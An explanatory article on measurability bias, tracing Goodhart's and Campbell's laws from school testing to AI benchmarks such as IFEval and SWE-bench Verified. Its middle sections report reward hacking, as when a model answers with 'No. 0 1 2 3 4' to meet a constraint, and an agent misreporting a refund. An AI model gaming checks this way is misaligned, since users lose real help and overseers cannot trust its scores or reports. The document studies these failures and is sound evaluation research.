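# Measurability bias in evaluation, from school tests to machine learning benchmarks

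## What measurability bias is and where the idea comes from

Measurability bias is the tendency to evaluate, reward and believe in what is easy to score at the expense of what is not. It can arise wherever people judge something large by a few figures, such as a school by its pupils' test results, a police force by the share of crimes it solves, or an AI model by the percentage of programming problems it gets right. In each case, a score stands in for the target, which is the broad ability or outcome that people want to know about.

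The bias develops in four steps. Suppose an education ministry wants to know how well twelve-year-olds write. First, it chooses a measure. Essays take hours to mark and markers disagree, so the ministry sets a spelling and punctuation test that a machine can mark in seconds. Second, officials lose sight of what the test leaves out. When the ministry publishes the results a year later under the heading "writing", officials who read them stop asking about argument or style. Third, effort shifts towards the test. Head teachers learn that the scores will decide their funding, and classes practise spelling in the hours once used for essays. Fourth, the scores become inflated, which means they rise by more than the target does. Spelling scores climb year after year while the children write no better than before.

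No step in this sequence guarantees the next. The ministry could set the spelling test and keep reading essays, and head teachers could ignore a figure that had no consequences for them. Four older ideas from quite different fields each describe part of the sequence.

### The streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy

The oldest of them began as a joke. In *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching in the square because "the light's better up here." He isn't described as drunk, but by 1945 the joke was about a drunk. In a joke dictionary from that year, transcribed in another message in the *Joke* thread, a policeman questions a drunk who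 is crawling around under a lamppost, looking for a quarter he dropped a block away.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan turned the joke into a criticism of research in a 1964 book on method in the behavioural sciences. He retold it with a house key and wrote that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in those sciences and in the philosophy about them. Kaplan had trained in a tradition that analysed example sentences such as "all crows are black". He thought philosophers had refined a tidy reconstruction of scientific reasoning and neglected the reasoning scientists actually use.

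People now call this error the streetlight effect, and it occurs when someone chooses what to measure. The searcher looks where it is easiest to look, although he knows, or could find out, where the key fell. The joke leaves out the possibility that searching in the dark is hopeless. Noam Chomsky has told the same story as a fair picture of science, which looks under the lamp because "It has no other choice." On that view, using a convenient measure is a mistake only if a better one was available, or if people forget that it may miss what they are looking for.

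The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of ignoring what cannot easily be measured. Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, coined the term in a 1971 speech to sales executives. He named it after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense whose faith in statistics he blamed for American failure in Vietnam. Yankelovich described four steps. First, people measure what is easy to measure, which he thought "okay as far as it goes". Second, they disregard everything else or "give it an arbitrary quantitative value", which he called "artificial and misleading". For example, a planner might enter 5 out of 10 for staff morale because the formula requires a number. Third, they presume that what they cannot easily measure is unimportant, which he called blindness. Finally, they say that it does not exist, which he called "suicide".

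The fallacy begins with the choice of a measure. The later steps are about how people come to overlook whatever the measure leaves out. This is a change in what they believe, and it doesn't require anyone to act differently to look good on the numbers. A minister could commit the whole fallacy alone, using figures that nobody had manipulated.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, was concerned with people who do behave differently. His law, from a mid-1970s paper, is that the more heavily people rely on an indicator to make decisions about society, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

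Campbell's police example, which he took from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, shows how both a number and the work behind it can be corrupted. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. They could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which falsified the number but did little else. A worse method was plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many such burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed, which raised the clearance rate and protected the real culprits.

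Campbell also compared vote counts and census figures in Chicago. The city took elaborate precautions against fraud in its voting and few in its census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. The vote counts had higher stakes, meaning that more rewards and penalties depended on them. Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", and he named some official statistics, such as the cost-of-living index, that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, so his law is better read as a tendency that grows with the stakes than as a rule without exceptions.

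He wrote that school achievement tests may well be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". But once the scores become the goal of teaching, he argued, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching as well. He pointed to an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where outside contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by saying that higher scores on that one test were the agreed goal.

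Goodhart's law grew out of a narrower observation about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. There are several ways to measure money, and each country chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, recalls in an account reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and published the papers the next year, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to the law.

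Goodhart calls the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. What he observed also has more than one possible cause. He concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed monetary relationships anyway. The best performer among several series also owes its place partly to luck, so the chosen measure would probably have performed slightly worse afterwards even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour. The law became famous for a third cause, which is that people under a control have a reason to adjust to it. Goodhart adds that the controllers react too. An authority that has committed itself to a target figure wants to show that it has met it, and may tolerate manipulation to do so.

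Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this version in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, restating a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Her "target" is a figure that people must hit, whereas the target of an evaluation is the broad ability that the figure is meant to measure. Her example was the 2.1, or upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

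Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that writers use the name so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably had the idea first. Goodhart's law in its original form describes the end of the sequence, when a figure stops tracking what it used to track. Campbell's law covers that too, and its second half also covers the shift of effort that comes before.

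### How a school test samples a subject

Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, describes an achievement test, the kind of test Campbell's remark concerns, as a small sample of behaviour from which testers estimate a pupil's mastery of a large domain. To test eighth-grade mathematics, testers first decide what the subject covers: arithmetic, measurement, plane geometry, basic algebra, perhaps data analysis. They then decide how much weight each part deserves and whether pupils need to know the quadratic formula. Item writers use the resulting blueprint to produce questions that sample from it. Testers leave some aims of schooling out of the blueprint, such as the motivation to learn and the ability to work in groups, because a large standardised test is poorly suited to measuring them.

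Koretz uses a vocabulary test as an example. A magazine wants interns with strong vocabularies, and since a typical adolescent knows far too many words to test, the publisher picks 40. Nearly everyone would get words like "siliculose" wrong and words like "bath" right, so the publisher chooses words such as "feckless" that some applicants know and others do not. Replacing "feckless" with the equally hard "parsimonious" would not change the average score over many applicants, but it would raise or lower some individuals' scores. This variation in individual scores is a form of measurement error, and a test with little of it is reliable.

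Reliability means only consistency, so a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable. Validity is more important, and Koretz applies the term to the conclusions people draw from a test, not to the test itself. A well-designed statistics exam is good evidence of a student's grasp of basic statistics but very weak evidence of her grasp of mathematics in general.

### A bad choice and a spoiled measure

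People who complain about metrics often don't distinguish between choosing a poor measure and spoiling a good one by reacting to it.

The man in Copley Square is looking in the wrong place. Looking there does not move his two-dollar bill, and he would be just as wrong if nobody else knew or cared about his search. The ministry that judges writing by spelling makes the same mistake on the day it adopts the test, before any teacher has heard of it.

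Koretz's vocabulary test goes wrong in the other way. Suppose someone obtains the list of 40 words and gives every applicant a short lesson on each word just before the test. Most applicants now score high, and those who paid attention to the lesson beat those who did not, whatever the size of their vocabularies. Koretz stresses that this can happen without any flaw in the test. The 40 words were informative because they represented thousands of others, but after the lesson, knowing them no longer indicates a large vocabulary.

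Fixing one error may not fix the other. Secrecy would have protected the vocabulary test, but a spelling test kept secret would still measure only spelling. A badly chosen measure misleads from the start, even when nothing depends on it, whereas a spoiled one is accurate at first and becomes less so as the stakes rise. A study that found such a measure valid when nobody cared about the score is therefore weak evidence once people do. In practice the errors compound, because a narrow measure leaves out more for people to neglect.

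### Benchmarks, graders and verifiable rewards

The counterpart of the school test in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, consists of problems that users and developers have reported in popular Python software, which the model has to fix by changing the code. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. Terminal-Bench consists of whole technical jobs, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. The tasks are a sample, like the 40 words, and the target is something much wider, such as competence at software engineering.

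In automatic scoring, a program marks the output without using judgement. It compares an answer with a key, counts words, or runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves correctly. Anthropic describes this method as fast, cheap and reproducible, but says it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against written criteria. It can handle an essay or a conversation, but it costs more than a simple program, may give different marks on different runs, and needs to be calibrated against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

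Most realistic tasks need a mixture of automated checks and judgment. In one of Anthropic's examples, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, has to deal with a frustrated customer who wants a refund. A program can check the company's records to see whether the refund went through, which is more reliable than trusting the agent's closing message, since that may report a refund that was never made. A program can also check whether the exchange stayed within ten turns. A person or another model has to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

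Grading by program is cheaper than grading by hand, which encourages evaluators to use it. Anthropic's documentation for developers has advised them to automate grading when possible, and to prefer many questions with a slightly weaker signal to a few graded by hand. This is sound advice for reliability, because results vary less with a larger sample. But a larger sample does not improve validity if the questions a program can grade differ in kind from those it can't.

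Automatic scoring is also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. Training on verifiable rewards is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and the result is the reward. If a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and three attempts end in the number given in the answer key, those three receive 1 and the other five receive 0. The algorithm then makes the steps that led to the matching answers more likely. The process repeats over many problems, and no person needs to read the attempts.

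In a school, a test score changes what pupils learn only after someone reads it and changes the lessons. When a model is trained on rewards from automatic checks, the score changes the model directly, so choosing a check also means choosing what the model practises. If the check covers only the final answer, an attempt that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one. If a set of unit tests misses a fault, code with that fault earns the full reward, and further training can make such code more common.

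## How ease of scoring decides what gets measured

Anyone who commissions a test works within a budget and a deadline. They also want two markers to give the same answer the same mark, and usually want to compare results across years or schools. These reasonable demands all favour tasks with short answers that are plainly right or wrong. Planners often drop tasks that cannot meet them before anyone has asked how much those tasks matter.

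### Machine-marked tests in schools

Suppose a state wants to examine 60,000 pupils. If an essay takes ten minutes to mark and two people mark each one, the state must pay for 20,000 hours of skilled reading. A scanner can mark 60,000 multiple-choice answer sheets in a few days, and it gives the same sheet the same mark every time. Human markers are less consistent. In a study published in 1912, the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent one pupil's English paper to teachers at more than a hundred high schools, and the marks ranged from 64 to 98 out of 100. A multiple-choice test removes that disagreement, and by the late 1930s IBM was selling a machine that marked answer sheets by detecting the electric current that pencil marks conduct.

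Multiple-choice questions can test more than memory. A good one might show a table of rainfall figures and ask which of four conclusions follows. But it can't show whether a pupil would have thought of the conclusion without seeing it in a list, or could explain it to someone else. A state that chooses multiple-choice tests because they are cheap is also choosing not to measure those abilities.

Frequent testing adds to the pressure to use formats that are cheap to score. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became US law in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. It required science tests only three times in a pupil's school career, and none in history, art or music. Congress had a reason beyond convenience to favor reading and mathematics, since children who can't read or do arithmetic struggle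 in most other subjects. Still, a state that tests seven grades every year has far more papers to mark than one that tests a single grade, so a cheap format saves it more money.

### Shared datasets with answer keys

AI developers face the same pressures more often because they retest a model after every change. A developer who compares 20 versions of a model on 500 prompts gets 10,000 responses. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, while a program can score them in seconds. If the developer publishes the prompts and the program, a rival laboratory can run the same test and get a comparable score without hiring the same readers.

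Cost matters even in the choice between two automatically scored tests. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter complains that many evaluators use HumanEval, a set of simple coding exercises, because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run. He thinks SWE-bench also covers only limited aspects of software development, so in his view the field is choosing the worse of two incomplete measures. Reiter works on AI that supports medical patients, and he has repeatedly seen models write things that would upset patients. He says he has tried and failed to get support for a benchmark of emotionally appropriate writing.

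### IFEval and the cover letter

Following instructions is among the most useful things a language model can do, but it is hard to grade. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can say precisely when a response has obeyed an instruction to "write with a funny tone". To avoid relying on human graders or model judges, they built IFEval, a benchmark that uses only instructions a program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words" or "your entire output should be in JSON output" (JSON is a data format for other software to read).

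IFEval has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts. Zhou and colleagues say they chose types that are "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", so an instruction could be included just because it was easy to check. They built the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request, such as a request for an essay. A language model then removed illogical combinations and reworded the rest, and the researchers edited the results by hand. Some of the prompts are still odd. One asks for a cover letter for a job at a technology company, with the word "the" used no more than once in the letter.

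Take a more plausible request of the same kind. Someone applying for a job as a museum receptionist asks a model for a cover letter of fewer than 200 words, with no commas, that uses the word "experience" twice. The checker counts the words, searches for a comma and counts the occurrences of "experience". It does nothing else. This letter passes:

"Dear Sir or Madam. I have experience. It is good experience. Goodbye."

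The first model's response has twelve words, no commas and the required word twice. Suppose a second model writes a persuasive 180-word letter that mentions the applicant's years at a hotel front desk and the museum's new wing. It also uses "experience" twice, but it has a comma after "Dear Ms Okafor" in the first line.

| What the applicant wants | What the checker does | Twelve-word letter | Persuasive letter |
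|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 words | Counts the words | Pass | Pass |
| No commas | Searches for a comma | Pass | Fail |
| "Experience" twice | Counts the word | Pass | Pass |
| A true account of her work | Nothing | Says almost nothing | Good |
| A reason to interview her | Nothing | None | Good |

IFEval's main score is the share of prompts for which the response follows every checkable instruction. The twelve-word letter gets full credit on this score, and the persuasive letter gets none. A second score counts each instruction separately. The persuasive letter gets two out of three on that score, which still ranks it below the useless twelve-word letter.

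Zhou and colleagues knew that a literal check can reject a response for a trivial reason, so they added a loose version of both scores. The program repeats the check after removing formatting marks, the first line or the last line, in case a model has opened with something like "Sure, here it is:". In this example, removing the first line removes the greeting and its comma, so the persuasive letter passes. The researchers warn that the loose version can also pass a response that broke its word limit. Neither version lowers the score of the twelve-word letter, because the program doesn't check whether it would help anyone get a job.

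Strong models do sometimes produce answers like this. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on IFBench, a newer benchmark that works like IFEval but with less familiar constraints. When they gave DeepSeek V4 Pro one request without any constraint, it wrote a substantive explanation that three model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they required the response to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker gave this full credit, while the judges gave it 2.00. The models that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the underlying request less well. These ratings come from other language models, so small differences between them may mean little, but the five-number response clearly doesn't explain anything.

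### How developers use IFEval in 2025 and 2026

IFEval is now used routinely. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, lists it under "Alignment Tasks", a much broader label than the test supports. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of advanced models, uses it to assess instruction following. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) calls IFEval's strict score per prompt the "standard metric" of a well-known public leaderboard and of most earlier work.

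The best models now get nearly everything right on IFEval. In the results that Alibaba Cloud published with its Qwen3.5 model, six leading models score between 90.9% and 94.8%. Qwen's model card gives 89.8% for a version with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, which is about one point below Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the six. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) puts the range at the frontier at 87–94% and predicts that IFEval will soon stop separating the leading models.

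Developers also use the checks for training. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), researchers attached constraints from IFEval's list to 60,000 prompts that people had typed into chatbots, then used them in training on verifiable rewards. In *LIFT* (2026), Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues point out that the constraints and their checkers are independent of the main task, so a model can earn the reward while neglecting what the user asked for.

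Yoon and colleagues measured the effect by training models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts with constraints from IFEval and a related list. On average, the share of IFBench prompts on which a model met the constraints rose from 27% to 45%, while the quality of the answers, as rated by a model judge, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Zhou and colleagues had picked IFEval's instructions to make evaluation easy, and three years later that choice was affecting what models learned to do.

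### A review of 445 benchmarks

IFEval could be an unusual case. The broadest evidence on how researchers choose what to measure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The articles came from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for articles about benchmarks and language models cut the initial 46,114 to 2,189. A language model then screened those for relevance, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these to select the final 445.

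The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each article: what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded. As a check, a second reviewer coded a random sample of 46 articles. Average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. That is only moderate, so the review's percentages are best treated as approximate. Even specialists answering the same questions often disagreed, which shows why people like answer keys.

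Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure. Experts contest nearly half of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", so only about two in five of all the articles gave a widely accepted definition. Slightly more than half of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a question in plain English. Nearly 29% used only tasks that researchers had made up for the purpose. About 12% took all their items from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, as an example of how a ready-made dataset can mislead. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's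 score on them is little evidence of how it would handle larger numbers.

About 81% of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, and 41% used nothing else. Only 13% used human ratings, and fewer than 2% relied on them alone. These figures fit the idea that ease of scoring drives the choice of task, but they don't prove it. The reviewers recorded what researchers did, not why, and some tasks, such as arithmetic, do have exact answers. Bean and three of his co-authors come closer to a motive in a later article, *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, where they write that making a dataset representative is usually "a trade-off between completeness and cost". The review also leaves out tests that companies build for their own use, which may be better or worse.

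Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. An experiment in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) shows how this can mislead. An AI research agent had to choose up to 5,000 training examples that would raise a small model's IFEval accuracy. It began by testing on 50 prompts, and an early selection scored 0.52 against a baseline of 0.48. The standard error of such a score, the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of prompts. With a score near 0.5 and 50 prompts, it is 0.07, nearly twice the apparent gain. The agent pursued that gain for about eight of its 15 rounds. Once it used all 541 prompts, the standard error fell to 0.021, and every selection turned out to have made the model worse.

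The same formula gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for a score of 93% on 541 prompts. Four of the six models in Alibaba Cloud's published results score between 92.6% and 93.9%, so the order of those four could easily be due to chance.

### Why people stop at a good-enough option

Cost explains why an evaluator might start with an easy measure, but not why a whole field would stay with one when a better measure would help everybody. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation in which nobody makes a mistake. It analyzes when true information about one research project can make the overall search for valuable projects go worse.

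In one model, several people choose among projects over two rounds. Each project has a low, medium or high value, which nobody knows at first. People see one another's choices as they make them, and after the first round everyone learns the value of each chosen project. In the second round, they can pick a project whose value they now know or try a new one. Several people can pick the same project without reducing its value, much as many scientists can build on one discovery.

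In one example from the paper, five people choose among five projects. A low project is worth 0, a medium one 6 and a high one 15, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. If nobody knows any project's value at the start, the five people spread out and try all five. In the first round, each expects to gain 3.6, the average value of an unknown project. In the second round, they all move to the best project found, which is worth about 11.0 on average. Each person expects 14.6 in total, and the group has a 67% chance of finding a high project.

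Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is medium. Someone who picks it twice earns 12. Someone who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first round. In the second round, she has a 20% chance of holding a high project and can otherwise fall back on the medium one, so she expects 7.8, for a total of 11.4. Everyone does better by taking the safe 12, so nobody explores, and each person earns less than the 14.6 they would have expected if they had known nothing about the projects.

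The group could do better with the information than without it. If four of the five explored the other projects while one took the medium project, the average would be about 15.4. But each explorer would bear the full loss from a failed attempt and share the benefit of a successful one, so each would rather leave the exploring to the others.

Partial data therefore makes the search worse when the known option is good enough that each person prefers it to exploring, but poor enough that the group would gain from finding something better. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, this happens when the medium project is worth between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range people explore anyway, and above it they lose little by settling. Learning that a project has low value does no real harm, because people avoid it, and learning that one has high value ends the search successfully.

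Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 180 participants in December 2024. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, a 20% chance of holding a ruby and a 20% chance of holding a diamond, worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In some of the 720 group rounds, the researchers revealed one gem at the start. When they revealed a ruby, the share of hidden mountains that groups explored fell by 38.6 percentage points compared with rounds where they revealed nothing, and groups were 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Their total earnings fell by only about 5%, since a ruby is still worth having. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect.

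Competition weakened the effect of revealing a ruby. When a mountain paid nothing once more than three people had chosen it, revealing a ruby still reduced exploration but not earnings. When only one person could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared.

The researchers found something similar in medicine. Among several thousand diseases, those with a moderately promising gene found before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later genetic breakthrough than those with only weak early leads. For Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, a moderate link to one gene, found in 1982, drew attention away from others, and scientists did not identify the gene responsible until 1999.

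A team that uses an established benchmark such as IFEval can have a publishable score the same afternoon. If it tries to build a better test of instruction following instead, it may spend a year on the work and fail, and if it succeeds, every other laboratory can use the result. A school district faces a similar choice between developing a good speaking test and buying the reading test its neighbours already use.

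The comparison with the experiment is imperfect. Participants knew what the ruby was worth, whereas people who use a benchmark may overrate it, which would make the problem worse. Benchmark users also gain from choosing what others have chosen, because their scores are then comparable. In the experiment, choosing the same option as others either had no effect on people's pay or reduced it, so people may favour a familiar option more strongly in evaluation than they did in the laboratory.

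### The case for automatic scoring

Comparability is also a large part of the case for easily scored tests. Zhou and colleagues published IFEval's prompts and code, so anyone can check a reported score one response at a time, and two people who run the program on the same response will get the same result. The *IFEval* guide in Inspect Evals, the UK government's shared library of AI tests, provides a single command that runs the benchmark. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* offers IFEval in a standard format alongside other benchmarks. A university group with little money can therefore test a company's model without the company's help.

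Automatic scores are also hard to dispute, since a developer can argue about whether a letter is persuasive but not about whether it contains a comma. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses IFEval to avoid the pitfalls of model judges, and keeps its default settings so that others can reproduce the result. Model judges do make errors. When Goldstein and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators, it scored 0.73 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

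A fixed test with fixed scoring also lets people compare models released years apart. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of IFEval's prompts, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43%. By 2026, a model with 4 billion parameters could score about 90%, though some of that rise may come from training on the types of instruction IFEval uses.

For some purposes the check covers everything that matters about an instruction. If a company feeds a model's output straight into other software, a response that is not valid JSON is useless however well written it is, and a program is the right tool for checking that. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems that a program scores by exact match. Bean and colleagues likewise consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, with some reservations. Scores have probably risen partly because test questions got into models' training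 data, and GSM8K's creators did not analyse models' errors. Bean and colleagues also want more clarity when people extend a result on maths problems to a claim about logical reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues call IFEval "unbiased", and in one sense it is, because the program checks every model's response in the same way. The bias comes from which instructions they included. The researcher shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, calls tasks that are easy to collect and fast to check "a practical compromise" and suggests giving benchmarks more accurate names. IFEval could be called a test of format and length, which would describe most of its 25 instruction types, and it would keep all of these advantages. Readers would also be less likely to mistake a score of 94% for a measure of how well a model does what people ask.

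## What automatic scoring leaves out

IFEval's checker passes a useless cover letter because it only counts words and looks for commas. Unit tests are a better automatic check because users care mostly about whether code works. But somebody has to read, repair and extend that code later, and code that works can still be hard to maintain. Researchers can find out how much the tests miss by showing code that passed to the people who would have to maintain it.

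### Passing the tests and getting accepted

In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in its *Research Update*, using just 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and its maintainers decide what to accept. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without showing it the tests. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

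The researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was acceptable without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these still got the core function wrong, and all four included too few tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or types. Except for errors in the core function, these faults were about as common among the attempts that had failed. Though four cases are few to judge from, this suggests that passing the tests was little evidence about the rest of the work. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

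METR's staff made these judgements themselves, knowing that a model had written the code, and both projects have very high standards. In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which maintainers judged the code without being told whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers recruited four maintainers from three projects that supply problems for SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

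The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the main comparison, they saw only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all others as rejected. METR asked them to review as they would in real life, except that they didn't have their projects' usual automated checks and were not to object if a change came without new tests. Excusing missing tests favoured the models, since 14 of the 15 attempts in the August study had lacked adequate tests.

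Maintainers also turn down good human work. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated 68% as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower than the tests' scores. METR's figures imply averages of roughly 58% from the tests and 33% from the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for how strictly they judge human work.

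The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on those 47 human changes. The standard error of a 68% acceptance rate on 47 changes is about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap stays well above zero across the whole range.

To check whether the maintainers were rejecting changes only over finishing touches, METR also asked how close each change was to an acceptable version and counted anything above 80% as a pass. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models still scored only about half as well as they had on the tests.

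The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the problem at all. The tests had missed these last two kinds of fault, which aren't matters of taste.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied from model to model, which a buyer who compared only test scores could not have known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus got only a few more changes accepted than its predecessor, but on many problems where its predecessor had failed the tests, it produced working solutions that fell short only in quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than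 Anthropic's models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

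### Tests that reject good work

The main comparison in METR's March study assumed that the tests never reject a good change. METR had some evidence for this. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. But METR had not picked those changes at random, and a month earlier OpenAI had published a much less favorable audit of the same tests.

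OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

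One problem is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that the diagrams include each variable's type. The tests begin by loading a function called "get_annotation", a name that the original programmer chose and the description doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem perfectly but gives its function another name fails before the tests check any diagrams. In another case, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

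Human reviewers had already missed these faults. SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 clean-up in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely than others to have bad tests. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no fair solution could pass their tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which would leave only about three points for a better programmer to gain.

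This audit weakens METR's assumption but doesn't overturn its result. If the tests wrongly rejected a working change on all of that 16%, and maintainers would have accepted those changes as often as the ones that passed, the models' average score from the maintainers would rise by nine or ten points. A gap of about 15 points would remain. The real correction is probably smaller, because models sometimes passed the faulty tests and sometimes failed them with code that was wrong anyway.

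OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Some of the tests were faulty, and the benchmark was contaminated, since leading models could recite some of the original fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that the company may also have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. That is a fair reason to be wary of the decision, but the problems and tests are public, so anyone can check that a description leaves out a function name the tests require.

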